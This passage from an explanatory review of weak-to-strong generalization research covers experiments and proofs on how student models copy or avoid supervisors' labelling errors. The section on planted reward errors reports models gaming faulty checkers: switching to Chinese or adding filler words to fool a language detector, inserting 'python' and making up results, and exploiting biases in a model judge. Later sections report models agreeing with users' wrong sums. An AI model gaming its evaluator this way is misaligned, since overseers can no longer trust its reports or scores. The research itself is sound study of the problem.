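The researchers then removed the pattern from the errors by flipping correct answers at random until the labels were as accurate as the earlier supervisors. Nothing in the features predicts these errors, and the students became substantially more accurate than the labels they were trained on.

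In a third version, the researchers used a supervisor with 300 features and flipped some of its labels at random. Students with access to all the features ended up about as accurate as the 300-feature supervisor was before the flipping. They copied the supervisor's simulable errors but not the random ones, as the argument from the loss predicts.

PGR can be misleading in this mixed case. Suppose a supervisor is 75% accurate and the experimenters flip 20% of its labels, so that 65% of the labels are right (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2). A student that recovers the supervisor's original answers scores 75%, and if the strong ceiling is 85%, its PGR is 0.5. That looks like solid weak-to-strong generalization, although the student repeats every simulable mistake. Human labels probably also mix careless errors with consistent misconceptions, and a student could appear to improve on its human supervisors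 by avoiding only the careless errors.

### Six patterns with the same accuracy

A probe is a very limited student, so Burns and colleagues also planted errors in the labels for full finetuning. For each dataset they prepared six sets of labels, all with the same error rate as a particular weak supervisor:

- the weak supervisor's own labels
- correct labels with random ones flipped
- correct labels with those on the longest prompts flipped
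- correct labels with those on the shortest prompts flipped
- correct labels with those flipped where the ceiling model was least confident
- correct labels with those flipped where the ceiling model was most confident and right

In the last set, the labels directly contradict what the student could otherwise work out. A student could fit them only by learning to reverse the answers it would have been most confident in.

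PGR and the benefit of methods such as the confidence loss both varied greatly between the six sets. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its student's accuracy. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a version of this for a simple class of students.

The researchers also tracked how often students agreed with their labels during training on three of the datasets. When the longest prompts were labeled wrongly, students learned the errors much sooner than they learned a weak model's errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training, because they learned from the correct labels and the errors had no pattern they could learn.

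Prompt length is about the easiest property for a model to detect, and a small model's errors are evidently harder to predict. Students with ordinary weak supervisors did well partly because their supervisors' mistakes were hard to learn, and training usually ended before the students had learned them all. Burns and colleagues warn that an experimenter could easily get good generalization by choosing a convenient error pattern, such as random noise, but that this would reveal little about human errors. Some human habits, like favouring longer replies, may be about as easy to detect as prompt length.

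### The objection from imitation saliency

Burns and colleagues say the first weakness of their design is that future models will probably be much better at predicting people than today's students are at predicting a particular small model. They call this problem imitation saliency. Larger students repeat fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but that is little reassurance, because the trend could reverse when the supervisor is someone the student can predict well.

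"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested an extreme version of the concern that models copy their supervisors' mistakes by making imitation trivial. The experiment added a sentence to every prompt saying that the speaker thought the candidate answer was correct, or incorrect, and then asked what the model thought. The stated opinion was always the weak supervisor's label, so a student could fit its training labels perfectly by repeating one word from the prompt.

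| | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the supervisor's answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

With naive finetuning, the students kept almost none of their advantage over their supervisors. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average result was low and varied widely. It may have failed on most tasks because it gives little weight to the student's own predictions at the start of training. If the student has already learned to repeat the supervisor's answers by the time that weight increases, the loss makes it more confident in those answers.

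The questions, students and labels in this test are like those in the original experiments, and the student should still know as much about the answers. The collapse therefore came from making the supervisor easier to copy. This confirms the conditional part of the objection, that naive finetuning produces copying when copying is easy enough, even in a model that could otherwise do better. It also means the good results on the original tasks depended on the supervisor being hard to copy.

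The test does not show that future models will find people this easy to imitate, because a human evaluator's verdict will not normally be in the prompt. The model would have to predict the verdict, which on a hard question might take more computation than finding the correct answer. Its predictions would also sometimes be wrong, whereas a word copied from the prompt always matches the label. Real cases should fall somewhere between the original tasks and this one, but the experiment has no intermediate settings to show how quickly PGR falls as copying gets easier.

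### Random and patterned labels in later studies

In the six-pattern experiment, the labels were wrong on every example that fit the pattern, such as all of the longest prompts. Real supervisors often mislabel only a minority of any recognisable kind of example. Khan and Misri (2026) tested this milder case in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They finetuned a 395-million-parameter language model that reads a message and picks one of several options, such as the department that should handle it. A larger language model had written and labelled the 2,818 training examples and 1,065 test questions.

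In one kind of corruption, each wrong label was chosen at random from the other options. In the other, each correct label had one fixed wrong replacement, the option that correctly trained models were most likely to confuse with it. For instance, mislabeled messages about logging in might always get the label for password problems. The actual error rates were slightly lower than the nominal 10%, 20% and 40%.

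| Errors in the training labels | Training labels that are right | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 86.9% |
| Random, 10% | 90.7% | 86.7% |
| Random, 20% | 80.6% | 83.5% |
| Confusable partner, 20% | 80.6% | 79.4% |
| Random, 40% | 60.9% | 78.1% |

When 20% of the labels were wrong, patterned errors reduced the model's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points and random errors reduced it by 3.4. The model was more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but slightly less accurate when they followed a pattern.

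With unlimited data, neither kind of error should have done much harm, because about 80% of the labels for each option were still right. The losses must therefore come mainly from training on limited data. Fewer than 3,000 examples were enough for a pattern of mistakes to do considerable damage. This weakens one reason for optimism about real training, which was that a few thousand flawed labels might be too few to teach a model its supervisor's peculiarities.

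The pattern may have been unusually harmful because it matched confusions the model was already prone to. Goel and colleagues' finding that students gain less from supervisors similar to themselves is consistent with this explanation. Khan and Misri didn't test a random fixed partner, so their results can't show how much of the harm came from concentrating the errors on one option and how much from choosing a confusable one. They also ran each corrupted version only once, and they chose the partners using the test questions, which may exaggerate the damage. But four runs with correct labels differed by only about 0.1 points in accuracy, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of four points.

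A simpler classifier without pretraining, based on counts of words and letter sequences, lost 6.9 points to the 20% random errors and 10.1 to the patterned ones. The pretrained model lost about half as much to random errors but only about a quarter less to patterned ones. This would be expected if a pretrained model's existing knowledge helps it ignore scattered mistakes but protects it less against plausible ones.

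The derivation from the loss also predicts that random errors will make a model less confident before they make it wrong. At 20% random errors, the model's average confidence in its answers fell from about 93% to 71%, far more than its accuracy did. Some of this drop came from a separate step that adjusted the model's confidence using the same faulty labels.

Models can tolerate much higher rates of random error in their training labels when a task has many possible answers, because the right answer only has to be more common than any particular wrong one. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes models that first learned an arithmetic task on numbers of up to 10 digits and then trained on their own answers for longer ones. In a further round with 19-digit numbers, the experimenters replaced some labels with random numbers of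 the same length. The models remained accurate with up to 80% of the labels replaced.

If the replacement digits are evenly spread, a label is right 28% of the time (the 20% of labels left alone, plus a tenth of the rest by chance), while each wrong digit appears only 8% of the time. The right digit is still the most common label, so the best-fitting model picks it.

The same experiments also compared randomly planted errors with errors that models made themselves. Models trained on self-generated answers did worse than models trained on randomly corrupted labels of similar accuracy, with the same amount of data and training. A model's own wrong answers are consistent with one another, so the next round of training reinforces them. Because these patterned errors are realistic, the comparison is a useful complement to experiments with artificial patterns like prompt length, though the task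 is far narrower than most human supervision.

### Planted errors in a reward

In the experiments so far, the labels were fixed before the student started training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and an evaluator scores them, so the evaluator's error rate can change as the model changes. The model may learn to produce the answers that the evaluator misjudges.

Errors in a reward come in two kinds. A false positive rewards a wrong answer, and a false negative rejects a right one. If both occur at random, at rates FP and FN, a right answer earns an average reward of 1 − FN and a wrong one earns FP. The difference is

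J = 1 − FP − FN.

With both rates at 20%, right answers get an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2, so in theory the errors should only slow training. At J = 0 the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero wrong answers get the higher average reward.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted random and systematic errors in a program that checks sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They used this checker to train two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. Random false positives or false negatives at rates of 20% and 50% delayed learning, but the models ended up close to the accuracy they reached with a perfect checker.

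Systematic false negatives had a similarly mild effect, because the models learned to avoid whatever the checker rejected. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to reply in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, almost every answer earned full reward by about step 50, and the models stopped improving. In other versions, the checker accepted any reply containing a particular word. Accuracy reached 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python", according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards.

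The two words differed in the behaviour that came with them. Models that learned to begin with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic much as before, but those that learned to mention "python" wrote code they couldn't run and then gave a made-up result.

Training reinforces this. The method compares several answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. If two of four answers are right and the checker is perfect, the right ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If one wrong answer contains "python" and the checker accepts it, the three accepted answers each get about +0.58 and the remaining one gets −1.73, so training strengthens the "python" answer as much as the right ones. Once every answer contains the word, all rewards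 are equal and the advantages are zero, so training no longer pushes the model back towards correct arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome for such triggers depends largely on how often the trigger appears in the model's answers before training and on its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing it would get from a perfect checker. Among triggers associated with wrong answers, common ones led to collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear because the model seldom produced them and the accurate part of the reward discouraged them.

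The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how the models ended up. When the researchers halved the range of nearly right answers it accepted, leaving only those on one side of the true value, the checker made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse. Using a perfect checker once every 10 steps mostly repaired the cases in which learning had stalled. Preventing collapse took a perfect checker every second step, and the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct work.

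These results support part of the evaluator-fitting claim and qualify another part. Unlike finetuning on fixed labels, reinforcement learning can amplify a mistake that an evaluator hardly ever makes at first. But the model has to come across the mistake before it can exploit it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which experimenters planted eight biases in a language-model judge. The trained models began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

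Across the 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. The evidence is strongest for false positives that a model can learn to trigger. A model can't exploit a wrong answer key in this way, and there the difference between random and patterned errors is less clear. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions at random, and the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 75.85% to 72.02%. Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers in the key with a model's own wrong answers, and average accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the key wrong and by 9.8 points with all of it wrong. Those losses are not obviously steeper than the loss from random flips. When Zhu and Kang randomised the whole key, training collapsed, so a fully random key did more harm than one made up entirely of a model's wrong answers.

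There are other reasons to be cautious about how well models tolerate random errors. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports good results with 60% of the answer key wrong, but with 90% wrong the model did worse than one trained on a single correct example. Of the survey's 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. One Qwen model gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test after training with entirely random rewards, possibly because it had seen the test during pretraining. A model that can improve with random rewards will also seem robust to errors in its rewards.

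### Describing the evaluator to the model

If a model will learn its evaluator's habits anyway, developers could describe those habits during training and ask for a better evaluator's judgement afterwards. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with planted errors. A user answers a one-digit addition problem, correctly half of the time, and the model has to say whether the user is correct. The reward depends on the evaluator's suggestibility, s, which varies randomly between 0.5 and 1.5 from problem to problem.

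| User's sum | Reward for "correct" | Reward for "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

In ordinary training, the model isn't given s, which averages 1. Agreeing with a wrong sum therefore gets the same average reward as rejecting it, so a model that always agrees with the user does as well on average as one that always judges the sum correctly.

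In evaluation-conditioned training, each prompt includes the evaluator's suggestibility as a percentage, from 33% to 100%. The model can then learn that rejecting wrong sums earns more reward when the evaluator is less suggestible. At test time, the prompt gives a suggestibility of 0%, which never occurred in training.

| | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
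| Ordinary training | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Training with the percentages shuffled | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Evaluation-conditioned training | 21.6% | 73.8% |

False agreement and accuracy add up to about 100% in most rows, so the false-agreement figures seem to be shares of all problems. Since only half of the sums were wrong, a rate of 47.4% would mean the original model already agreed with nearly every wrong one.

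The model already tended to agree with its users before training, and the reward, on net, neither encouraged nor discouraged this. The experiment is therefore not evidence that a faulty reward teaches a model to agree with its users. Ordinary training did not remove the habit. The shuffled percentages didn't help either, so the improvement came from accurate information about the evaluator and not from the extra text.

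The improvement was also unreliable. The researchers trained nine models that differed only in their random seed, and three of them still tended to agree with wrong sums. If those three stayed close to the original rate of agreement, the other six must have averaged roughly 10%. The conditioned models agreed with more wrong sums as the researchers raised the suggestibility percentage stated at test time, while the models from the two comparison conditions agreed at a high rate at every percentage.

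In a second experiment by Harris and colleagues, training did instil a flaw. They finetuned a model on political writing with known progressive or conservative slants, then measured how evenly it treated opposing views. The original model, told to be unbiased, was even-handed on 82.0% of paired prompts. Ordinary finetuning reduced this to 49.8%. When the training prompts described the slant and the test prompt asked for an unbiased perspective, the finetuned model was even-handed on 64.8%, which recovered a little under half of the loss. An automated judge scored the responses. It came from the same family as the model that wrote the training text, and Harris and colleagues treat these results as only a rough indication.

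A model trained in this way still fits its evaluators. Developers rely on it to generalize from flawed evaluators to one without flaws, so they must know what the flaws are and describe them accurately. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a model might instead use the description to infer which real evaluation process is in use, and ignore a description that matches none of them. One-digit addition is an easy test of this, because the model can easily check the sums itself and some real people are not suggestible. An evaluator who could detect every trick in the SmartVault would be much further from anything in the training data.

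## Mathematical accounts of which errors a student inherits

The experiments with planted errors show that the pattern of a supervisor's mistakes matters as well as their number. Several mathematical papers address which mistakes a student must copy, which it can drop and which it cannot learn at all. In all of them, a student trained only on a supervisor's labels can improve on those labels only if something keeps it from fitting them perfectly. The papers differ on what prevents the perfect fit, and most of them study models simple enough to solve exactly.

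### Mistakes that would cost the student elsewhere

A student that gives similar examples the same answer may be unable to copy one mistake without making others. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) turns this idea into a theorem.

Suppose a supervisor labels 100 negative film reviews and wrongly marks 20 as positive. Each of those 20 has two paraphrases of its own among the 80 correctly labelled reviews, and the student always gives a review and its paraphrases the same answer. If the student calls all 100 reviews negative, it disagrees with 20 of the supervisor's labels. If it copies the 20 mistakes, it must also call their 40 paraphrases positive, so it disagrees with 40 labels. The student therefore matches the supervisor's labels more closely by answering correctly than by copying the mistakes.

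This resembles the majority rule that follows from minimising the loss. Each mislabelled review and its paraphrases form a group on which the supervisor is right two times out of three. But a group consists of examples that the student treats alike, so the groups depend on the student as well as on the examples' content.

The neighbourhood of an example is a set of similar examples, such as its fluent paraphrases, and a student is robust at an example if it gives the same answer throughout the neighbourhood. The theorem considers all the examples with the same true answer and requires that the share the supervisor mislabels, α, be below one half. The expansion c measures how well the neighbourhoods of the correctly labelled examples cover the mislabelled ones. If a student is right and robust on a large enough share s of the correctly labelled examples, the neighbourhoods of those examples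 must contain more than a share c·s of the mislabelled ones.

Let D be the share of labels the student disagrees with and R the share of examples where it is not robust. Lang and colleagues prove that

student error ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αR / (1 − 2α),

provided that the student disagrees with its label, or is not robust, on at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the examples.

Without expansion, the best upper limit on the student's error would be D + α, because the student could be wrong both where it disagrees with the supervisor and where the supervisor is wrong. With expansion, if α is 0.3, c is 0.9 and the student is robust everywhere, a student that disagrees with 30% of the supervisor's labels is wrong on at most 19.5% of the examples. If it agreed with every label, the upper limit would be negative, which is impossible, so no fully robust student can copy the supervisor perfectly here. A student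 that is right about a correctly labelled review, and gives its paraphrases the same answer, is also right about any paraphrase that the supervisor mislabelled.

Not every student is robust in this way. Lang and colleagues describe a supervisor that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise leaves it unlabelled. A student that only counts words can fit these labels perfectly by giving weight only to those two words. It repeats all of the supervisor's mistakes and has no basis for classifying reviews that contain neither word.

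The researchers tested a similar rule on real film reviews. The student was a linear classifier on a pretrained language model's features, and the neighbourhoods consisted of machine-written paraphrases. The student's errors are the worst of five runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated expansion | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Supervisor's error | 11% | 33% |
| Highest student error the theorem allows | 5% | 37% |
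| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews, where expansion was high, and did slightly worse than the supervisor on positive ones. It disagreed with 12% of the supervisor's labels on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones. The formula for yes-or-no tasks implies that it repeated roughly one in seven of the supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews and three in five on positive ones. These rates are rough because the worst figures may come from different runs.

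The student also did better than guessing on reviews that the rule left unlabelled, with error rates of 16% and 29%. The theorem for such cases requires the unlabelled examples to have labelled neighbours. Film reviews with and without the word "horrible" are close neighbours, but a SmartVault plan that nobody can follow may have no simple counterpart to serve as its labelled neighbour.

Checking expansion also requires the correct answers, because the experimenters must know which labels are wrong. Even with those answers, computing expansion exactly is infeasible for large datasets, so Lang and colleagues estimated it with a heuristic search.

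### A gain equal to the misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied tasks with numerical answers and found a simple relation between how much a student improves and how badly it fits its labels. Let T be the true answers, W the supervisor's predictions and S the student's, and write ‖W − T‖² for the average squared difference between W and T. They call ‖W − S‖² the misfit. Their main theorem makes three assumptions:

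- The student's possible predictions form a convex set, which means that any blend of two of them is also possible. This holds when the model's internal features stay fixed and training adjusts only a linear output layer.
- That set contains the truth, T.
- Training finds the member of the set closest to the supervisor's predictions, W.

Under these assumptions, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit:

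‖S − T‖² ≤ ‖W − T‖² − ‖W − S‖².

The proof treats the three sets of predictions as the corners of a triangle. Because the student's set is convex, it contains the whole line from S to T, and no point on that line can be closer to W than S is. A small step t from S towards T changes the squared distance to W by

−2t⟨W − S, T − S⟩ + t²‖T − S‖²,

where the angle brackets stand for the average product of the two differences. For a small enough step the first term dominates, so the change can avoid being negative only if ⟨W − S, T − S⟩ is zero or less. The angle at S is therefore at least 90 degrees. If it is exactly 90 degrees, Pythagoras' theorem gives

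‖W − T‖² = ‖W − S‖² + ‖S − T‖².

A wider angle makes the side from W to T even longer, which gives the inequality. If the student trains an unrestricted linear output layer, the angle is exactly 90 degrees, so the gain equals the misfit.

If the student can represent the supervisor's predictions exactly, its misfit (its disagreement with the supervisor) is zero and it copies every error. Otherwise, all of the misfit counts as improvement. Developers could in principle use this to estimate a student's gain without correct answers, since the misfit depends only on the student and the supervisor.

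The result depends heavily on the assumption that the student can represent the truth. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for a student whose best possible squared error is ε, but it adds a term proportional to √ε. If ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1, so this term could outweigh a modest gain even when ε is small. Further terms account for limited data and shrink as the number of labels grows.

### Errors within the student's reach

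Li and Cai give an exact account for students of this linear kind, building on a mechanism that they credit to Charikar's group and others. They split the supervisor's error into a part that the student's features can express and a part that they can't. The student's squared error is then

A + the part of the supervisor's squared error that the student can represent,

where A is the error that the student would have after training on correct labels.

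For example, suppose people grade essays, and their scores differ from true quality for two unrelated reasons. They favour long essays, which adds an average squared error of 4, and neat handwriting, which adds 1, for a total of 5. Two students learn from these scores, and both have features that can express true quality perfectly, so A is zero.

One student reads typed transcripts, so it can detect length but not handwriting, and it ends with an error of 4. The other sees a scanned excerpt of the same size from every essay, so it can detect handwriting but not length, and it ends with an error of 1. Both have the same labels and the same number of examples. Each student improves on the graders by the amount of its misfit, which is 1 for the first and 4 for the second.

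In Li and Cai's example, supervisors with an average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of either 3 or 6. A floor of A = 2 would give these figures if the rest of the error were 1 in the first case and 4 in the second. The student with an error of 6 is worse than its supervisors because its own limitations add more error than it avoids by dropping some of their errors.

A less accurate supervisor can therefore be the better teacher. For example, a student inherits no error from a supervisor with a squared error of 4 if it can reproduce none of that error, but it inherits an error of 1 from a supervisor with a squared error of 2 if it can reproduce half. In a simulation with structured errors, Li and Cai found a rank correlation of only 0.34 between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student, compared with 0.70 when the errors were unstructured.

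Their work also shows why a developer cannot safely use misfit in place of correct answers. They construct two situations in which the developer would see the same examples, the same labels and the same trained student, with a misfit of 1 in both. But the student's squared error is 3 lower than the supervisor's in one situation and 1 higher in the other. The situations differ in a part of the truth that the student's features cannot express. The student does worse than the supervisor when the supervisor was right about that part, because the student discards correct information, and does better when the supervisor was badly wrong about it. The developer would need some correct labels to find out which situation is the real one.

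For a model trained on human judgements, the relevant quantity is therefore how much of people's error it can represent. A model with a salient concept of what people would say could represent more of that error.

### Stopping before the errors arrive

Even a student that could represent all its supervisor's errors may not have learned them by the time training ends. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, studied two-layer networks with a random first layer, where only the output weights are trained. The supervisor has few neurons and learns the task as well as its size allows. The student has many more neurons and could reproduce the supervisor's predictions, including its mistakes. It does better than the supervisor only if training stops early.

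Stopping training early helps because the student learns some patterns much faster than others. When training is gradual and starts from zero, the share of a pattern the student has learned by time t is 1 − e^(−ψt), where ψ is the pattern's learning speed. Suppose the truth follows a pattern with speed 1 and the supervisor's errors follow patterns with speed 0.01. At time 5, the student has learned 99% of the truth but only 5% of the errors. By time 500, it has learned 99% of the errors too. If the student learned the errors faster than the truth, stopping early would make things worse.

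*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives the error of an infinitely wide student at every stopping time. If training runs to the end, the student's error exactly equals the supervisor's. Stopping earlier can reduce it, at best, to about the square of the supervisor's error, a limit that Medvedev and colleagues had already established.

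The square comes from splitting the supervisor's error into two parts. Suppose its squared error is 0.1, on a scale where always answering zero would give an error of 1. For a target made up of a single kind of pattern, supervisors of this size capture on average 90% of the target. The missing 10% contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared error. The other 0.09 varies between supervisors, depending on each one's random features. Early stopping can filter out most of the 0.09 but not the 0.01, because the missing 10% of the target is absent from the labels of every supervisor of this size. If the analogy holds for human supervisors, early stopping would remove some of an individual's quirks but leave the misconceptions that everyone shares.

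Oliveira and Paquette show that a student can reach the squared error when the target has a single level of complexity. Their proof relies on an assumption about random features that their simulations support but they do not prove. When a target mixes simple and complex patterns, one stopping time may not suit them all. Choosing the time is also a practical problem, since Burns and colleagues found their best stopping points by checking against correct answers.

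### Other sources of improvement

A penalty on large weights can have a similar effect to early stopping. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses ridge regression, which is linear regression with such a penalty. A supervisor whose penalty is too small fits the noise in its own training data. The best penalty equals the noise variance times the ratio of features to examples, so it is 0.5 for a supervisor with 100 features, 200 examples and a noise variance of 1. If that supervisor uses 0.1, a student with a suitable penalty of its own can filter out some of the noise. If the supervisor uses 0.5 or more, no student of the same kind can beat it, because the student would only shrink predictions that are already small enough.

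A student can still beat a perfectly tuned supervisor if its penalty suits the task better, for instance because it applies mainly to features that don't matter. Moniri and Hassani suggest that good pretraining could provide this advantage. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that, with suitable penalties, the student's error can fall faster than the supervisor's as models and datasets grow.

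*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) allows the student to learn new features during training. In its model of image data, an image of a dog may show an easy clue such as the face, a hard clue such as the tail, or both. The supervisor is a linear network that cannot use the hard clue, so its labels are right only half the time on images that show just that clue. The student, a nonlinear network, can learn the hard clue from images that show both, because the supervisor can use the easy clue to label those images reliably. The student can then classify images that show just the hard clue.

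Oh and colleagues prove that, when data is plentiful, this student can reach almost zero error while still disagreeing with many of the labels it was trained on. In their experiments, training the student until it fitted every label raised its error close to the supervisor's.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) gives a model in which a student can outperform its supervisor without having any advantage over it. Both are linear models with the same features and training rule, and neither uses a penalty or early stopping. The supervisor learns from noisy data and labels m new examples for the student. If m is at least as large as the number of features, the labels determine every weight and the student becomes an exact copy. With fewer labels, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the training rule picks the smallest. This choice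 discards some of what the supervisor learned, and the student outperforms the supervisor when it discards more noise than signal.

The student does better only for certain values of m, because too few labels carry too little of the truth and too many reintroduce the noise. Depending on the noise and on how unequal the features are, these values can form one range or two, or include every m below the number of features.

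### When copying returns

Each account identifies something that blocks copying, and so also implies when copying should return.

| What blocks copying | Account | When copying returns |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled examples resemble correctly labelled ones | Lang and colleagues | The student can tell them apart |
| The student's features cannot express the error | Charikar and colleagues; Li and Cai | The features can express it |
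| Training stops early | Medvedev and colleagues; Oliveira and Paquette; Oh and colleagues | Training continues until the student fits every label |
| A penalty limits the student's weights | Moniri and Hassani | The penalty is negligible and labels outnumber features |
| There are too few labels | Zeinalpour and Najafi | Labels outnumber features |

Under nearly all of these accounts, therefore, a student copies its supervisor's errors if it can express them, has plenty of labels and trains to the end. Language models show some signs of the same behaviour. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) of distillation, in which one language model trains on another's outputs. Past a certain number of labels, adding more made the student overfit to its supervisor and lose its advantage, even when it had much more capacity.

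A Bayesian argument leads to a similar prediction. Suppose a student begins with many hypotheses about where its labels come from, gives each a probability, and raises the probability of those that predict the labels well. If one hypothesis is an exact copy of the supervisor, it will have most of the probability after the student has seen enough labels.

As in EleutherAI's account, the number of labels needed for the student to favour copying its supervisor depends on its starting preference for the truth. If the supervisor is wrong 30% of the time, the student can treat the labels as exact copies of the supervisor's answers or as true answers with 30% random mistakes. Each label favours the first hypothesis by about 0.88 bits on average, which is the earlier loss of 0.61 converted to bits. If the supervisor's answers take 10,000 more bits to describe than the truth does, and the student's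 initial probabilities reflect this, the copying hypothesis becomes as probable as the other after about 11,350 labels. If the mistakes follow a simple rule that takes only 50 bits to describe, this takes about 57 labels.

The argument assumes that the student's hypotheses include the supervisor, which may not be true even if the student is larger. Suppose a supervisor gives equal weight to two theories about a coin, "always heads" and "always tails", and labels each toss by choosing one of them at random. Its labels look like the tosses of a fair coin. A student could contain both theories and many others but not "fair coin", and then none of its hypotheses would match the labels.

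The example depends on the supervisor labelling each toss separately. If the supervisor picked one theory and applied it to the whole sequence, the labels would be all heads or all tails, and the student could match them easily. Even so, a model is guaranteed to be able to reproduce another only if it is much more capable, just as a computer needs far more power than an old games console to reproduce the console's behaviour exactly. On this view, moderately stronger students may be unable to imitate their supervisors, but much stronger ones can.

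One proposed remedy is to cap the total weight of the supervisor's labels. The copy starts with a 10,000-bit disadvantage, which it makes up after about 11,350 labels at full weight. Giving each label a tenth of that weight would only delay this to about 113,500 labels. But if the weights shrink as labels accumulate, so that their total never exceeds that of 5,000 full-weight labels, the copy gains at most about 4,400 bits and never catches up.

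The same limit does not stop the simple rule, which wins after the equivalent of 57 labels. It stops only mistakes that are complicated for the student to describe. A tighter limit would stop more mistakes but also restrict what the student learns about the task. Developers would have to decide how much their supervisors' labels are worth, and the proposal has no worked-out method for doing so. The limit also would not help with a student that favours imitation from the start.

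### Why larger students can still copy less

These predictions describe what happens with enough labels and training. Burns and colleagues compared students of different sizes on the same limited data, so the finding that larger students repeat fewer of their supervisors' mistakes doesn't necessarily contradict them.

In the Bayesian example, suppose a larger student favours the truth by 20,000 bits because its pretraining taught it more about the task. It would need about 22,700 labels before it started copying the supervisor's errors, compared with 11,350 for the smaller student. Only the smaller student would copy with 15,000 labels, but both would with 30,000. Larger students could therefore copy less in every experiment run so far and still copy fully with more data.

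The theoretical results also show that a student's size alone doesn't determine which errors it can express. In the essay example, the student with the lower error could have more or fewer features than the other, because the error depends on whether those features detect the graders' biases. A large language model may lack the features needed to reproduce a particular small model's mistakes, whereas the linear probes had such features and barely improved on their supervisors.

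In these models too, a large student does not necessarily copy its supervisor's mistakes. Oliveira and Paquette's student is infinitely wide and still improves on its supervisor if training stops early enough. In a second setting, Zeinalpour and Najafi give the student more features than the supervisor. When labels are scarcer than features, too many labels eliminate the student's improvement. When features are scarcer, the student improves only if it has more than a certain number of features, and extra labels then help.

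If larger models are better at predicting people, as the objection from imitation saliency holds, pretraining might shorten the description of human mistakes faster than it strengthens the student's bias toward the truth. Larger models would then start copying mistakes after fewer labels. An experiment could test this by increasing the number of labels and the size of the student together, using a supervisor whose mistakes are easier to predict with larger models.

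### How far the proofs reach

Most results that give exact errors concern linear models with fixed features, trained on squared error. Linear classifiers on pretrained image models nearly fit this description, so the theory applies fairly directly to the experiments in which AlexNet labelled the images. Finetuning a language model, however, also changes its features. Moniri and Hassani cite evidence that these changes are often small enough for a linear approximation. But linear theory cannot explain why, as they also note, Burns and colleagues got substantially larger gains by updating the features than by training only an output layer.

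Oh and colleagues analyse a student that learns features, but only for a two-layer network and images made of three patches. They criticise earlier work for relying on abstract conditions without showing that ordinary training meets them. Lang and colleagues' theorem, for example, covers any kind of classifier, but it applies only if the trained student is robust and fits its labels closely enough.

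Several of the accounts also assume what developers most want to find out. For example, Charikar and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the student's features can express the truth. This assumption is reasonable for film reviews but unproven for questions that no person can answer.

The proofs are most useful as counterexamples to general claims. Zeinalpour and Najafi's student fits every label it receives and still beats its supervisor on new examples, so fitting flawed labels perfectly does not always reproduce their flaws. Li and Cai's examples show that a student's disagreement with its supervisor is not reliably an improvement. To apply either result to human feedback, researchers would need to measure how much of people's error a language model can express and how many labels the model needs to learn that error. All of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data.

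## Training on easy examples and testing on hard ones

All the supervisors considered so far get some of their labels wrong. Developers could avoid this by asking people to label only the examples they can judge reliably. The model would then have no mistakes to copy, but its behaviour on cases people cannot judge would depend on how it generalizes from the easy ones, as with the two reporters in the SmartVault example.

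Experimenters cannot score a model on questions that nobody can answer, so they test it on hard questions with known answers and leave those answers out of the training data.

### School questions and college questions

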